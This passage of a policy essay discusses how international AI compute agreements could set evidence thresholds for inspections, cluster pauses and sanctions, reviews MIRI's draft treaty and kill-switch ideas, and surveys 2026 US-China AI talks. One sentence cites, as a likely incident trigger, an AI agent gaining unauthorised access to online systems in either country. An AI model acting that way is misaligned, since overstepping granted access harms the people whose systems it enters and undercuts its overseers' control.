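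Requiring a second, independent signal before a pause would make sabotage harder, because the attacker would have to fake both, but it would also make real violations easier to miss. The better safeguard is to require more evidence for more serious consequences, so that one signal is enough for a visit but not for a penalty. Visits triggered by a meter should not count towards an annual limit. Inspectors should also look for signs of a break-in, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's review of abusive requests could be a model for dealing with accusers who invent evidence.

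### How large an automatic consequence should be

Some consequences are too serious to be decided by a formula agreed in advance. The MIRI researchers mention, without including it in their draft, that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. They also mention chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Either method would make a response immediate, but a false alarm or an unrelated dispute could then shut down computers that hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on.

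Automatic penalties on that scale can also make a finding less likely, as President Clinton's complaint about compulsory sanctions suggests. Technicians might be reluctant to certify an alarm if they knew that doing so would start a trade war.

O'Neill's rule gives a way to match the consequence to the evidence. Written as a probability instead of odds, it is

probability needed = *h* ÷ (1 + *h*)

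where *h* is the harm of taking a step wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly holding back. The values of *h* below are assumptions for illustration.

| Step | *h* | Probability of cheating needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra visit | 0.05 | 5 per cent | Automatic |
| 14-day pause of one cluster | 0.25 | 20 per cent | Automatic, unless the board stops it |
| Suspension of chip sales | 1 | 50 per cent | Vote of the board |
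| Broad sanctions | 3 | 75 per cent | Vote of the board or governments |
| Military attack | 20 | 95 per cent | Governments |

The previous section's lower estimate, a 30 per cent chance that a flagged site is cheating, is high enough to justify the visit and the pause in this table but far too low for the measures listed below them. The pause should therefore not depend on a finding of violation, and nobody should treat it as one. If governments and newspapers regarded every pause as an accusation, a pause would harm an innocent operator much more, and the threshold for ordering one would have to be higher.

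### Will governments bind themselves?

A powerful state may refuse any rule that lets foreigners stop its computers. Even states that accept such a rule may reject the result when it goes against them. Russia and China endorsed the snapback mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran in 2015 and disputed its result ten years later. A rule agreed in advance can only settle which side has to persuade everyone else, and cannot make a government obey.

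In a later essay, MIRI responds to the doubt that states would keep such promises. It argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would accept intrusive checks and would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of countries that refused them. It concedes that the political will does not exist today, and guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even under its agreement. MIRI may be right about leaders with that belief, but it says little about what would persuade those who doubt the danger and hope to win the race.

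A more promising approach is for the governments to begin with small steps that either side can undo. They could agree to answer each other's questions within five days, then to allow one visit a year to a data centre that the host has chosen. If this worked, they could test a pause on a cluster whose operator volunteered for it. Each rule could expire after a year unless both governments renewed it, so neither would have to trust the other for longer than that. However, trust may grow more slowly than AI improves, and a visit to a site that the host chose would reveal nothing about hidden ones. The visits would still show how often compliant sites cause alarms, which the governments would need to know to set a sensible threshold.

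The MIRI draft includes a similar sequence as one possible path. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and secure communication channels. They would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, notify each other before large training runs, and test methods of checking chip use before accepting limits.

### What the United States and China have agreed

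In late 2026 the United States and China were near the start of that sequence. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

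The channel is mainly for accidents, and it needs its own rule for when it should be used. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the September summit had already produced.

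In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA reported that no written statement included this understanding. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The two governments have not agreed on any limit on AI training, so there is no rule for monitors to verify or for a trigger to enforce. They also have not promised to tell each other before a large training run begins.
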